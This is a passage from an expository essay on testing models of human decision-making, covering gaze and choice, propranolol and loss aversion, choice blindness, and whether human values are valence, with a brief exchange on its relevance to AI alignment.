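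Suppose one person has a threshold of 1 and a rate of 0.5, and another has a threshold of 0.5 and a rate of 1. Both choose the better option 73% of the time, but the first takes 0.92 seconds on average and the second takes 0.23. The times show that the first person is more cautious and gets weaker evidence than the second.

Response times don't show why the evidence is weak. If *v* depends only on the product of attention and the gap, as votes can, then a near tie and a large gap that is hard to see can produce the same choices at the same speed. Xing argues that response times contain the information needed to tell these cases apart, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because it included no large gaps that were hard to see. People also differed sixfold in how sharply their choices followed the gap. When one line was one 5-degree step closer, the fitted curves imply that the least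 sensitive person chose it 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. To interpret a slow answer, a modeller would first need to time the same person on similar comparisons with known answers. Xing also cautions that judging angles is not the same as having a preference.

For a given gap, each extra second people spent looking at one line was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 71%. This doesn't show that looking influenced the choice, because people may have looked longer at the line they were about to choose.

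### Different processes with the same response times

Response times can count against an explanation. In *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, people favoured a default option set by their prior preferences. They may have started closer to the threshold for choosing the default, or they may have paid more attention to it and so gathered evidence for it faster. A head start matters most for quick decisions, while a faster rate keeps affecting the choice for as long as the person deliberates. The head-start explanation fitted the data better.

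That kind of conclusion depends on what the researcher assumes about the noise. Suppose a model has no noise during a decision. Evidence for each option grows at a steady rate, the first option to reach 1 wins, and the rates change from one choice to the next. If a choice took two seconds, the winner's rate must have been 0.5 per second, and if it took one second, the rate must have been 1. The loser's rate only has to be lower. Some distribution of rates will therefore exactly reproduce any choices and times a researcher records, including any that a drift diffusion model would produce.

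Researchers avoid this by assuming that the rates follow a particular distribution, such as a normal one, so their conclusions about the process rest partly on that assumption. The mimicry is harmless for some purposes. Researchers who fit a drift diffusion model to choices simulated from two competing pools of neurons can still recover how distinct the options were, even though the fitted model contains no neurons. But they cannot learn from the fit how strongly the pools inhibited each other.

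### Steering people's eyes

People tend to look more and more at an option just before they choose it. Mullett and Stewart (2016), in *Implications of Visual Attention Phenomena for Models of Preferential Choice*, found the same pattern in models where gaze moves at random. If evidence for an option grows faster while a person looks at it, they are most likely to reach the threshold for choosing it while looking at it. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show a loop in which looking at something increases liking and liking leads to more looking.

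A researcher can test whether gaze affects choice by controlling what people look at. Tavares and colleagues use a version of drift diffusion in which the option outside a person's gaze counts for less. While the person looks at A, evidence for A over B grows at a rate proportional to

V(A) − θ·V(B),

and while they look at B, at a rate proportional to θ·V(A) − V(B). If θ is 1, gaze doesn't matter. In the experiment with lines, the best estimate was 0.36.

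If two snacks are each worth 2 to someone with that θ, the rate is 1.28 towards whichever snack they are looking at. If they spend two-thirds of the time looking at A, the average rate is 0.43 in A's favour, the same as if they had divided their gaze evenly and A had been worth 0.63 more than B. If they dislike both snacks, at −2 each, looking longer at A shifts the average rate towards B.

Armel and colleagues (2008) tested both predictions in three experiments, reported in *Biasing simple choices by manipulating relative visual attention*. People were 6% to 11% more likely to choose an item they liked when they had looked at it for longer, and 7% less likely to choose an item they disliked. According to *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, a review of such experiments, the longer look lasted 900 milliseconds and the shorter one 300. The result for disliked items is more informative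 because a longer look should have helped those items too if people simply chose whatever had become most familiar.

The same review concludes that people choose what they have looked at longest rather than what they really prefer. The effect of looking time is too small to support that, since it changes at most about one choice in ten. It may also be smaller outside the laboratory. In *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, 50 adults chose between foods that either both stayed visible or each appeared only while the person looked at its place on the screen. The effect was about half as large when both foods stayed visible, as they would on a shop shelf.

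*Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* reproduces the effect with a model of someone who uses limited attention as well as possible, so the effect also does not show that attention makes people choose badly. A modeller who treats the shift in choices as an error is adding a normative assumption.

Philip Pärnamets and colleagues (2015) tried a less direct method with moral questions. They picked one of two answers at random as the target, tracked people's eyes, and asked for a decision as soon as the person had looked at the target for long enough. People chose the target about 58% of the time. But this method controls when people decide, not where they look. If someone's opinion wavers and their eyes follow it, the method will tend to ask for a decision while they favour the target, even if looking has no effect on the opinion. When Ben Newell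 and Mike Le Pelley (2018) used a similar method, they found a small effect on perceptual judgements and none on moral ones.

In a second experiment, Tavares and colleagues used the method with 20 people judging lines. A trial ended once a person had looked at the target line for at least 800 milliseconds and at the other for at least 200. If this took more than three seconds, the researchers asked for a choice anyway but excluded the trial from the analysis. These exclusions removed 24% of trials, which could have created a bias by itself. If people had favoured the other line in all the excluded trials, the target would have won 66% of the rest without gaze having any effect. However, the researchers report that the exclusions did not qualitatively change their results. They also showed the target line alone for the first 450 milliseconds or so, which does control what people see. Choices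 shifted towards the target, as the model predicted.

### A drug that may reduce loss aversion

*Determinants of Propranolol's Selective Effect on Loss Aversion* (Sokol-Hessner et al., 2015) tested whether bodily arousal contributes to loss aversion. Each participant made choices about gambles once after taking propranolol, a beta-blocker that reduces some effects of noradrenaline, and once after taking a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which pill was the placebo.

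A drug could make people accept more gambles without changing how they feel about losses. Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount, counts losses 2.25 times as much as gains, and has a β of 1. The table shows how often they accept two gambles, each with an even chance of winning or losing. One drug lowers their loss aversion slightly, to 2.125. Another doesn't change their loss aversion but halves β, which makes their choices noisier.

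| Gamble | Placebo | Drug that lowers loss aversion | Drug that adds noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $10 or lose $5 | 35% | 42% | 42% |
| Win $10 or lose $3 | 84% | 86% | 69% |

A researcher who offered only the first gamble couldn't tell the drugs apart. Offering both gambles would reveal the difference, because the noisier person would turn down the better one more often. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues therefore estimated loss aversion, attitudes to risk and consistency separately. They report that propranolol reduced loss aversion but didn't affect attitudes to risk or consistency.

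The reduction depended on a person's initial loss aversion and on their body mass index, which matters because the same pill is a larger dose for a smaller person. *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, a systematic review by Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues (2024), describes the result more cautiously than the original paper does. It reports that the 80 mg dose had no overall effect on loss aversion in the 47 subjects, and that the link with dose came from a post hoc analysis, one that researchers choose after seeing the data.

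Effects that depend on a person's starting point need care. Anyone whose measured loss aversion is unusually high on the placebo day will probably score lower on the drug day even if the drug does nothing, because part of the high score was chance. Measuring the starting point in a separate, earlier session avoids this, since chance then affects the placebo and drug sessions equally.

Other drug studies give only partial support. An earlier experiment with 32 people found that propranolol made them less sensitive to the size of possible losses, but only when they were likely to lose. If noradrenaline increases loss aversion, raising it should make people more loss-averse. Yet in one experiment reviewed by Sarmiento and colleagues, men became less loss-averse after taking 20 mg each of yohimbine, which raises noradrenaline, and hydrocortisone, a form of the stress hormone cortisol. Another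 experiment with 10 mg of each found no effect. *Beta-adrenoreceptor blockade abolishes atomoxetine-induced risk taking* reports that a drug that raised noradrenaline also made rats less sensitive to losses. Sarmiento and colleagues say there is tentative evidence that propranolol reduces sensitivity to losses.

Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) found that neither cortisol nor noradrenaline changed how people shared money or how consistent their choices were. A planned trial, registered as *molecular basis of loss aversion*, would test how propranolol affects four kinds of decision in about 60 people. This would be a more direct check on the 2015 result.

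### Asking people for their reasons

None of the 20 people in the second experiment with lines reported noticing that their eye movements affected when each trial ended, so asking them why they chose a line would not have revealed this influence.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) produced a more striking failure. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only about 13% of these trials, or about 26% if we include trials where they later said they had suspected something. In the rest, they usually gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

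A reason that refers to a feature of the wrong face can't be an accurate account of the original choice. People may still know their reasons in other situations. The faces were unfamiliar, little depended on the choice, and someone who thinks they chose the photograph in their hand will naturally look for reasons in it. People's reports seem more reliable when they describe how they understand their options. In the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, people who described two riskless payments correctly went on to choose the larger one far more often than those who didn't.

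A modeller can test a stated reason by treating it as a prediction. If the ticket buyer says they enjoy waiting for the draw, the modeller can offer some tickets with an immediate result and others with a delayed one. If the buyer pays more for the delayed tickets, that supports the explanation. If they pay the same for both, they probably buy tickets for some other reason.

### When one intervention changes several things

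An experiment can show that a drug or a display changed people's choices without showing which part of the decision process it changed. Propranolol, for example, seems to affect more than the response to losses. Hauser, Moutoussis and colleagues (2018), in *Beta-Blocker Propranolol Modulates Decision Urgency During Sequential Information Gathering*, gave 40 mg of it to some of their 60 subjects, who then gathered less information before deciding. Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement*, found that the same dose made people more likely to judge it wrong to harm one person to save several.

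These results suggest another explanation for the reduction in loss aversion. Someone on propranolol might mind losses as much as before but spend less time considering them. The losses would then count for less in the choice, and fitting a model that leaves out attention would give a lower estimate of loss aversion. Recording where people look during the gambles would help distinguish the two explanations, because they predict different patterns of gaze. The difference matters to anyone advising the person, because if only attention has changed, the person may regret a loss as much as before.

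Researchers can also check for side effects directly. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* tested how two drugs affected people's reluctance to cause pain. The researchers also measured people's pain thresholds, moods and loss aversion, and found that neither drug significantly changed pain thresholds or loss aversion. These results make it less likely that the drugs worked by dulling pain or by changing how people felt about losses in general. They can't rule out small side effects, or changes in something the researchers didn't measure.

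Even complete control over a system may not be enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to an accurate simulation of the Atari games console's processor, which has 3,510 transistors. Engineers know exactly how this processor works, so the researchers could check every conclusion. They disabled one transistor at a time and recorded whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others.

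A neuroscientist might conclude that some of these 385 were "Donkey Kong transistors". The causal finding would be correct, because Donkey Kong fails to start without them. But the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which that game needed and the other two games didn't. A fourth game might need them too. Similarly, if blocking a brain signal stopped someone from buying lottery tickets, the signal might be part of what makes the person want a ticket, or the person might need it to read the price.

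Recording the processor's activity was misleading in a different way. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether activity in one part helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, which certainly exists.

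Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains, which differ in many ways. They studied only three games, and only during startup. They think disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one addition. They note that finding a task that uses only one function of the brain is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

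## Apply the tests to the proposal that values are valence

Anyone who wants to intervene on a person's values needs a theory of what to change. In the 2020 notes mentioned in the first section, Worley proposes that values are valence, the goodness or badness that the brain attaches to a state or thought. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence about valence, so the proposal is a useful case for trying out the tests.

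### Values before decisions, preferences after

In Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), a person's values are the inputs to the internal process that generates their decisions, and they determine what that process decides. Preferences are statistical regularities in the resulting decisions. "The buyer prefers the ticket to $4" summarises past purchases and doesn't cause new ones, unless the buyer notices the pattern and acts on it. Worley's best guess is that the inputs are "valence as modeled by minimization of prediction error". On this account, the brain keeps predicting what it will sense, and a close match between prediction and sensation feels good while a poor match feels bad.

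Worley admits to often "explaining rather than predicting". Worley also calls the model both descriptive and causal, because it is meant to identify the mechanism, down to the level of neurons, behind what people call their values. The causal claim is much harder to establish than the descriptive one.

Rohin Shah, who worked on the simulations in which a neural network learned people's biases, reviewed the notes in a newsletter on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Shah agreed that people are confused about human values but doubted that they must resolve the confusion before building safe AI. Shah's friends are confused too, but Shah thought AI systems like them, only far more intelligent, sounded broadly fine. Shah also questioned whether what generates values is easier to model than the values themselves, since evolution generated humans but humans are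 easier to model than evolution.

Worley replied that friends are safe partly because they have little power, whereas a very capable system that pursued a slightly wrong measure of someone's wants could turn a small error into a disaster. Worley accepted that the generator is harder to model, but expected methods based on behaviour to fail because they need normative assumptions and may miss preferences that a person has had no occasion to act on. Shah answered that Worley had asserted the danger of small errors without arguing for it, and that people judge their friends on much more than behaviour.

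Shah questions whether the project is necessary, which leaves open whether values are valence. Worley's point about normative assumptions also applies to Worley's own approach, because a researcher still has to assume which brain signals represent what a person wants. Another reader granted that the brain may rate most decisions on a single scale, valence, but denied that this makes valence the same as a person's values, arguing that values belong to a more abstract description of the person.

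### Two kinds of prediction error

"Prediction error" can mean an error about sensations or an error about rewards. An error about sensations is the gap between what a person expected and what happened, so every surprise increases it. *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain* (2026) describes a current academic view of this kind, which links good feelings to an internal model that fits its surroundings and bad feelings to one that fits poorly. An error about rewards is the reward received minus the reward expected, so a pleasant surprise produces a positive error. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* uses this distinction to explain why good feelings go with successful predictions in studies of perception but with unexpected winnings in gambling tasks.

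Suppose a student expects a grade of 70. The table shows the valence of three possible grades if valence equals the grade itself, the error in predicting the reward, or minus the size of the surprise.

| Grade | Outcome | Error about rewards | Error about sensations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 55 | −15 | −15 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 | 85 | +15 | −15 |

An 85 is as unpleasant as a 55 only in the last column. The other two columns rank the grades identically, and a researcher can tell them apart only by comparing students with different expectations. For example, a student who expected 90 and gets an 85 has a reward error of −5.

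A theory of values must also explain choices, and errors about rewards cannot do this alone. Someone who owns the $25 ticket and knows its chances expects $2.50. Their average reward error is

0.1 × $22.50 + 0.9 × (−$2.50) = 0.

The same is true of any lottery if expectations are accurate, so a person who wanted only large reward errors would have no reason to choose one lottery over another. Someone who wanted only to avoid surprises would always choose the ticket's riskless mirror, because the average size of the surprise is zero for the mirror and $4.50 for the ticket. Explaining why people buy tickets therefore requires something more, such as a good feeling from expecting a reward.

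### Valence as a learned evaluation

Steven Byrnes's *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* supplies this by treating valence as a judgement on thoughts. When someone thinks of opening the window, a positive signal keeps the thought active and may lead to the action, while a negative signal makes the brain discard the thought and try another. The brain learns these judgements from past rewards, and innate circuits add responses to things like pain and food. Learned judgements can also attach to concepts. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, liking the moon raises the valence of any thought that involves it.

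On this account, one action can have several valences. Going to the gym may appeal to someone when they think of it as keeping a resolution, but not when they think of the noise and the smell. Valence also differs from pleasure. A cold person may dislike climbing the stairs but still be motivated by the thought of fetching a sweater.

Byrnes says it should feel "almost tautological" that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone names an action they hated but took anyway, Byrnes replies that something about it must have motivated them, perhaps the idea of getting it over with. So no choice could contradict the claim about valence. Byrnes also claims that the brain contains a single signal with these properties, which learns from past rewards, and that claim could be false.

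### What makes people happy during a gamble

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between sure amounts and gambles while in a brain scanner. After every two or three choices, people rated their happiness on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The best model was

Happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + Σ γ^(*t*−*j*)·(*w*₁·CR + *w*₂·EV + *w*₃·RPE),

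where the sum runs over each trial *j* up to the present trial *t*. CR is the sure amount, if the person chose it. If they gambled, EV is the gamble's average return and RPE, the reward prediction error, is the payout minus that average. The forgetting factor γ averaged 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had only 8% of the effect of £1 won just now.

All three weights were positive, and *w*₂ was smaller than *w*₃. For a gamble that pays *R*, the terms combine into

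*w*₃·*R* − (*w*₃ − *w*₂)·EV.

Suppose *w*₂ is 4 and *w*₃ is 8. A £2 win then adds 12 points of happiness if the gamble's average return was £1, but only 10 if it was £1.50. The two weights would be equal if happiness followed payouts alone, and *w*₂ would be zero if happiness followed only the error at the end of the gamble. In the results, *w*₂ lies between zero and *w*₃. Someone who thinks happiness follows reward errors could also count a good offer as a pleasant surprise, but if surprises at the offer and the payout counted equally, *w*₂ would again equal *w*₃.

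The model explained 47% of the variation in the average person's ratings. People earned £28.51 on average but were no happier at the end than at the start. All three weights were also positive among 18,420 people who played a version on their phones. Weights from the scanner group predicted ratings in the other experiments, though less accurately. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, lists a preregistered replication from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) again found a larger weight on errors than on expected value, in four groups totalling more than 1,000 people.

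The evidence against the outcome-based rival is less decisive than it looks from these numbers. When Rutledge and colleagues hid some of the results from 21 people, a model that used reward errors explained a median of 43% of the variation in happiness, compared with 39% for one that used payouts instead.

### Students and their grades

Gambling for a few pounds might not resemble the things people care about most. *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (University of Miami, 2020) describes a study that used exam grades instead. Shortly after each exam, William Villano and colleagues asked 249 students to predict their grades. After seeing each grade, the students reported their feelings every 45 minutes for about eight hours. The researchers chose a model using data from 93 of the students and tested it on data from the other 156.

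| Effect in the test group | On positive feelings | On negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Grade minus predicted grade | 3.10 | −2.69 |
| Grade itself | 0.21 (not significant) | −0.69 |

Better-than-expected grades made students feel better. This contradicts the simplest version of Worley's proposal, under which a pleasant surprise should feel as bad as an unpleasant one. The effect on positive feelings took more than six hours to fall by half, and the effect on negative feelings took more than eight. But the researchers could not assign expectations at random, so students who predicted low grades may have differed in other ways from those who predicted high ones.

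The strength of the effect also varies between people. Villano and Heller (2024), in *Depression is associated with blunted affective responses to naturalistic reward prediction errors*, studied 687 people receiving grades. Good surprises improved mood less in people with more symptoms of depression, but these people reacted normally to bad surprises and to the grades themselves. If people's values come from valence, this difference should also appear in their choices.

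### Which expectation counts?

Some researchers have found that prediction errors fully explain how people feel, and others that they explain only part of it. In an earlier study of perceptual decisions, people felt better when they expected an easy trial and when the trial was easy, but not when it was easier than expected. *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* reports a modified version of the task. When its analysis counted errors relative to the whole block of trials as well as the single trial, only errors mattered. A researcher who can choose which expectation to measure errors against after seeing the data has a good chance of finding an error that fits.

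Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, try to avoid this by comparing patterns of effects. Suppose each extra dollar received raises valence by 8 points and each extra dollar expected lowers it by 5. If valence depended only on reward error, the two effects would be equal and opposite, so these numbers fit a mixture of 5 points for error and 3 for reward. In their first study, 101 people chose between two images and then saw the payoffs for both. Valence depended on rewards, on errors and on how the chosen image compared with the other.

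In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task that separates errors in predicting a win from errors in predicting the reward. 75 people repeatedly bet on one of two cars. They could see the prizes, which were random, but had to learn each car's chance of winning. If someone thinks their car has an 80% chance and it wins, the error about winning is 0.2 whatever the prize, but the reward error is 2 points for a prize of 10 and 18 points for a prize of 90.

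Happiness followed the error about winning. The model based on that error had a BIC that was better by 399 when the chances stayed fixed and by 240 when they changed. Yet when the same people chose a car, they gave prize size about as much weight as the chance of winning. Prize size therefore strongly influenced their decisions but had little effect on how happy they felt afterwards. This counts against treating happiness ratings as a measure of the inputs to decisions, although the prizes were only points.

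### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has long argued that the brain handles wanting a reward and liking it separately. In experiments reported in 1998, he and Terry Robinson destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats still made the facial movements that normally accompany a pleasant taste, so they seemed to like the sugar without wanting it.

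"Valence" could refer to either wanting or liking. Byrnes's signal is closer to wanting, while a question about how happy someone feels probably measures something closer to liking. The happiness equation could therefore be correct about feelings but describe the wrong signal for a theory of decisions. A modeller would also need a normative assumption to decide whether wanting or liking represents the values of a person who craves something they no longer enjoy.

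The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *On Valence* that valence represents how good or bad something is for an organism in evolutionary terms. A representation can be mistaken, so on this view valence would be evidence about value rather than value itself. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that people's goals also differ from what evolution selected for.

### Do feelings guide choices?

Parr and colleagues tested this link in three learning tasks. People tended to repeat choices that had made them feel better, even after the analysis allowed for how much money the choices had paid. Money also had an effect of its own, but this does not rule out the claim that valence is the only input to decisions. Ratings measure feelings imperfectly, and people gave them on only some of the trials. If money affects feelings in ways the ratings miss, it will seem to have a separate effect even if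 it works entirely through feelings.

Feelings can also predict choices in a different task. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, measured how much people's happiness changed when they received more or less than a partner. These reactions predicted how generous the same people were in a separate game. A concern for fairness could have produced both, so the result doesn't show that the feelings caused the generosity.

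The evidence that errors about feelings guide choices is weaker. *How do emotions and reward guide social decisions?* describes experiments in which people received unfair offers, such as a partner keeping 90 cents of a dollar. People who felt worse than they had expected were more likely to punish the partner, beyond what the money could explain. Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion and prediction errors*, point out that in a model that includes both the feeling and the error, only the feeling predicts punishment. The feeling may already reflect what the person expected, so the analysis can't rule out a role for errors.

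### The dark room

If people want to avoid surprises, they could sit in a dark, silent room, where almost nothing unexpected happens, but hardly anyone wants to do this for long. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues replied to this objection in 2012 that a dark room is unsurprising only to a creature that expects to live in one. People expect food, warmth and company, so an empty room soon produces large prediction errors. Worley similarly answers that some predictions are fixed or very slow to change, so people act to make them come true.

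A prediction that never changes when it turns out to be wrong is more like a goal. Engineers call it a set point, like the temperature on a thermostat, and Worley has accepted that term. But with set points, the account can produce the same results as its rivals. Suppose valence is minus the distance between a grade and its set point. With a fixed set point of 100, grades of 55, 70 and 85 have valences of −45, −30 and −15, which rise in step with the grade, as in the outcome account. If the set point is always 50 above the student's forecast, a student who expects 70 gets −65, −50 and −35, which are the reward errors in the first table minus 50. A defender who can choose the set points afterwards can therefore match either rival exactly, so the account has almost no restrictiveness.

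Curiosity creates the same difficulty. Programmers often reward learning machines for visiting unpredictable states so that they explore, and evolution may have done something similar in people. Worley suggests that one part of the brain has a set point for surprise and makes a person restless when there is too little of it. This explains why people seek novelty, but it also means that neither seeking surprise nor avoiding it would count against the account. Familiar habits are equally ambiguous, since someone who eats the same five dinners may like familiarity or may just like those dinners.

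Researchers can test the account when they know the set point from another source. In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although the salt had always tasted unpleasant to them. A set point for salt predicts this behaviour, whereas an evaluation stored from past tastings does not. Byrnes's account can also accommodate it, because it lets innate drives such as hunger change the valence of a thought.

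### How the proposal does on each check

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the data can reveal | Partial pass | Ratings separate outcomes from errors if expectations vary, but choices alone don't reveal set points |
| Noise | Not faced | Worley gives no rule for turning valence into choices |
| Simulation | Not faced | Wang and colleagues could recover the weights in the happiness equation, but Worley's model has no equation to simulate |
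| Flexibility | Fails | Free set points let it imitate its rivals |
| Prediction | Not faced | The happiness equation predicts new people's ratings, but it uses errors about rewards, not sensations |
| Diagnostic tasks | Simplest version fails | Good surprises feel good |
| Interventions | Not faced | Researchers have yet to change valence alone and see whether choices follow |

Two brain results come close to the last check. A drug that raised dopamine increased the effect of reward errors on happiness, but this is evidence about the causes of a feeling rather than its effects. In the 2014 scanner study, activity in the ventral striatum correlated with later happiness, but a test of whether that activity mediated the effect of past rewards on happiness found no significant result.

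Byrnes's account is the closest rival to Worley's. In both, valence is the signal that drives decisions, but they differ on where valence comes from. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher could give people two decks of cards. Every card in one deck plays the same tone, while each card in the other plays an unpredictable tone. For a random half of the people, the predictable deck pays $2 a card and the other pays $1. For the rest, the payments are reversed. The researcher then announces that both decks will now pay $1 a card, and lets people choose between them without showing any further payments.

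If valence comes from errors about sensations, both groups should choose the predictable deck. If it is an evaluation learned from rewards, each group should lean towards the deck that used to pay more, at least for a while. Anyone who proposes a set point for surprise would have to measure it in an earlier session and use it to predict which deck each person will choose. Even then, the two groups should make the same choices on average. Explaining a difference between them by adding a set point for money would turn the proposal into the rival account, in which valence is learned from rewards.
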